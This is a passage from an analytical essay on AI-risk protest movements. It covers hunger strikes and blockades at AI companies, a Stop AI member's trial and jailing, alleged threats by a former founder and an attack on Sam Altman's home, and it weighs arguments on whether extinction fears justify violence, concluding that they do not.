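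Even a careful division of labour fails if outsiders can't tell the groups apart. In the discussion with Elmore, one participant blamed PauseAI for Stop AI's interruption of a talk at an effective altruism conference, then apologised for the mistake. Ministers and voters know the groups far less well than he did, so they are even more likely to blame PauseAI for tactics it forbids.

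## Civil disobedience, threats and violence

People who can't tell the campaign groups apart may also confuse very different kinds of protest. AI campaigners have openly held hunger strikes, which risk only the strikers' own health. They have also blocked company doors, which may break the law but doesn't injure anyone. Police have linked a few individuals to threats or violence, and in one case a campaign group itself raised the alarm.

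### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to AI development. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet soon began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to commit to a conditional pause.

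One of the London strikers told Dazed, a British magazine, that if the head of Google DeepMind says everyone might die from this technology, his actions should match. Several researchers from Google DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, but many more walked past looking at the ground. Trazzi ended his hunger strike on the advice of two doctors in the second week of September, after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter continued for 30 days, until, he said, his body "was beginning to shut down". Morgan reports that the strikes attracted plenty of press coverage but no response from either company.

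Hassabis's remark at Davos four months later was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no sign that the hunger strike influenced it.

On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began posting daily updates on a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to develop better ones), stop training AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). He was still on hunger strike on 2 December.

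Callender hopes to embarrass Anthropic. He said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, and he plans to protest against OpenAI next. He has set eight conditions but would stop if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could therefore end the strike by meeting the easiest one.

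One of Callender's demands is a warning that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic has already warned investors, in the papers for its stock-market flotation, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Pho reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). Repeating this to users would cost far less than 80% of the company's revenue. But giving in to one hunger striker may encourage others to make larger demands.

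### Blockades and a jail sentence

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused, so officers issued citations and cut the chain.

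Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, a defence that excuses an illegal act if the defendant was trying to prevent a more serious harm. Under California law, the defence also requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, that the act did not create a greater danger than the one she feared, and that a reasonable person would agree it was necessary.

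Stop AI saw the trial as a chance to put the risk of extinction before a jury. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a public event and served Altman with a subpoena to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena the next month. Stuart Russell did testify for the defence.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four misdemeanours, which included trespassing and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She went to jail on 14 August and was probably the first person jailed for protesting against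 AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*.

The verdict doesn't show that the jurors dismissed the danger. A juror who believed everything Russell said could still have thought that chaining one office door would not reduce the risk, or that Kaufmyn could have protested just as well from the pavement.

The trial attracted little attention at first. About 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference before it began, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Newspapers in several countries reported on Kaufmyn when she went to jail, so her jailing publicised her views more than defending the blockade in court had.

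Kaufmyn said Stop AI would now concentrate on persuading the city's politicians, but on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its members sat down outside Anthropic's headquarters and blocked the doors. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, then cited and released them. Former researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic had joined a separate, lawful rally there earlier that day, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, warned the crowd about companies' plans to automate AI research. Pho estimated that more than 100 people demonstrated that day.

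### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

On 21 November 2025, after its co-founder Sam Kirchner had walked out of a planning session, Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group feared he would attack OpenAI's staff and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its offices that day.

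These are Stop AI's allegations, although San Francisco police also warned that Kirchner might be a violent threat to OpenAI. A judge issued a warrant for him the same day, but for missing a hearing in the blockade case, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. At her press conference, she pleaded with him over the livestream to get in touch, saying the group was worried about him.

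If Stop AI's account is right, a founder abandoned the group's commitment to nonviolence and his colleagues reported him. Their reporting him would be good evidence that they took the commitment seriously. But the case would also show that a group's promise of nonviolence doesn't guarantee that every member will keep it, even one who helped write the rules.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, on suspicion of attacking Altman's home. An hour after the attack, they arrested him outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine reports that he had a manifesto warning that AI would cause humanity's "extinction".

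That Sunday, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property. Fortune reported later that week that it was still unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman.

Some people online blamed "AI doomers" for both events, although an arrest doesn't prove guilt and a manifesto doesn't show that a campaign group encouraged its author. Fortune pointed out that anger about AI had been growing for years among a much broader public, including people worried about jobs and the environment. That is a fair reason to be cautious about blaming one movement for anger at AI, but this manifesto still appears to be connected to the fear of extinction.

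### Does a high p(doom) justify drastic action?

Some critics argue that campaigners can't really believe AI will kill everyone, because if they did they would resort to far more drastic measures. Pho also notes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their willingness to take such measures. The argument that they should take them has four premises:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
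2. Lawful methods will not stop it in time.
3. Drastic action would make extinction less likely.
4. With so much at stake, any action that reduces the risk enough is justified.

High stakes are a reason to be more careful about actions that might make things worse. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, which can seem to justify violence, but the same calculation applies to actions that backfire. Suppose an attack had a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 5% chance of raising it by one point. On average it would raise the risk by 0.04 points, or 3.2 million expected deaths, in addition to anyone the attacker killed.

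Violence would be very unlikely to stop AI development, because no single person or building is essential to it. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work. Altman returned within a week. Even if one company stopped, its rivals in the United States and China would carry on.

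Violence would also damage the cooperation that a halt needs. A halt would require governments to negotiate, companies to admit inspectors, and employees to report cheating. The researchers who stopped to talk to hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind would be much less likely to do so after an attack on their colleagues. Politicians who might have supported a treaty would worry about appearing to reward the attackers.

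For many people these practical objections are secondary. They reject the fourth premise outright because they think killing or injuring someone is wrong even when it would prevent greater harm. Defenders of drastic action might reply that people are allowed to use force in self-defence. David Krueger, speaking in support of Kaufmyn, said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging non-violent action, but his comparison could unintentionally suggest that force is justified, since most people think they may use force against a gunman.

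The comparison fails because someone facing a gunman knows who is about to kill them and may have no other way to survive. An engineer at an AI company is working on a system that might contribute to a disaster, at an unknown date, after many other people have made their own decisions. Some of the engineer's colleagues work there to prevent that disaster.

Estimates of extinction risk are also much too uncertain to justify violence. If people could use violence whenever their own estimates seemed to justify it, someone who thought that delaying AI would cause millions of deaths by postponing cures could attack campaigners for a halt. This uncertainty doesn't rule out a halt in the same way, because governments can hear opposing evidence before they impose one and can lift it if they turn out to be wrong.

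A person can therefore have a very high p(doom) and sincerely reject violence. Peaceful law-breaking is easier to defend, because its participants don't injure anyone and usually accept their punishment, though that doesn't show that it helps their cause. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who feared that nuclear weapons would destroy humanity, spent a week in prison at 89 for his part in a civil disobedience campaign.

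### Yudkowsky's proposal for enforcement by states

Yudkowsky has proposed that governments use force to uphold an international halt. In his 2023 article in *Time*, he argued that countries should limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in countries outside the agreement. He also argued that governments should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

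He distinguishes this from violence by individuals, which he rejects. Governments would announce the limit and the consequences in advance, so any country could avoid an attack by not building the forbidden data centre. A lone attacker would act without authority and would not stop other developers. All laws depend to some extent on the possibility of force, and someone who wants police to enforce fire regulations isn't encouraging citizens to burn down unsafe buildings.

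This is a sound reply to anyone who reads the article as a call for private violence, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wise. A country that had never signed the treaty would probably regard an airstrike as an act of war. If a strike carried a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, its expected death toll would be 1% of the world's population. It would then have to lower the probability of extinction by more than one percentage point to save lives on balance. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% could believe that it would, but someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% could not, because the risk could fall by at most 0.1 points.

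An airstrike might also fail to stop the project. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. A government whose data centre was bombed might likewise build the next one underground.

### Are warnings of extinction to blame for violence?

Émile Torres predicted in 2025 that people in AI safety might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing, according to Transformer. Kirchner, who allegedly made threats later that year, was a founder of Stop AI, a group that had criticised Yudkowsky and that Torres supported, though Torres condemned Kirchner's alleged actions. The case is therefore poor evidence for blaming Yudkowsky in particular. Extinction warnings in general may still have contributed, since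 one of Stop AI's banners read "AI Will Kill Us All".

Warnings of extinction could well contribute to violence. If the manifesto reflects why someone attacked Altman's home, the attacker might not have done it if they had never heard that AI could kill everyone. But a warning can contribute to a crime without making the speaker responsible for it. A great many people have heard the same warning, and almost none have attacked anyone.

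What a speaker tells people to do makes a large moral difference. Someone who warns of extinction and asks for a treaty gives listeners a peaceful way to respond. The podcast host John Sherman, by contrast, once said the "proper reaction" to the risks was to burn down AI laboratories. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement in 2025, then quickly parted ways with him when the remark came to light.

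Researchers who stay silent about a danger they believe in deprive the public of a chance to prevent it. If Hubinger had kept his estimate to himself for fear of provoking an attack, voters and legislators would have had less reason to demand protection from a harm far greater than that attack. His silence wouldn't have removed the warning from public debate either, since Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Anthropic mentioned existential risks in its flotation papers.

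This is a strong argument for warning people, but it doesn't justify every way of warning them. The Stop AI member who interrupted the effective altruism conference in 2025 called the speaker a "murderer". Someone who tells an audience that extinction is certain, that politics is useless and that particular people are murderers gives them little reason to stay peaceful. A speaker can describe a frightening risk honestly while admitting the uncertainty, explaining what people can lawfully do and saying why violence would make things worse.

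### How researchers and campaign groups responded

After the lockdown at OpenAI, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, and stressed its commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised a small protest with Kirchner in 2024. Both accounts may be true, since PauseAI may have worked with him before he founded Stop AI, but the protest helps to explain why outsiders associate the groups.

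Some researchers have been much more sympathetic to peaceful law-breaking. Stuart Russell said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". Krueger said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. He had also openly urged people to take direct action. Russell's support is less clearly an endorsement of blockades, and IBTimes UK cautions that researchers who share Kaufmyn's fears don't necessarily approve of her methods. But the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety to achieve their aims.

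There is no good causal evidence on how the Kirchner case or the attack on Altman's home affected public support for AI safety. Research on other movements suggests that violence is more likely than peaceful disruption to damage public support for moderates as well as radicals. PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply in the summer and autumn of 2026, so the attack in April evidently didn't stop it from recruiting. But people who volunteer for PauseAI usually know what it stands for, so any damage is more likely among people who had barely heard of the movement before they read about the attack.
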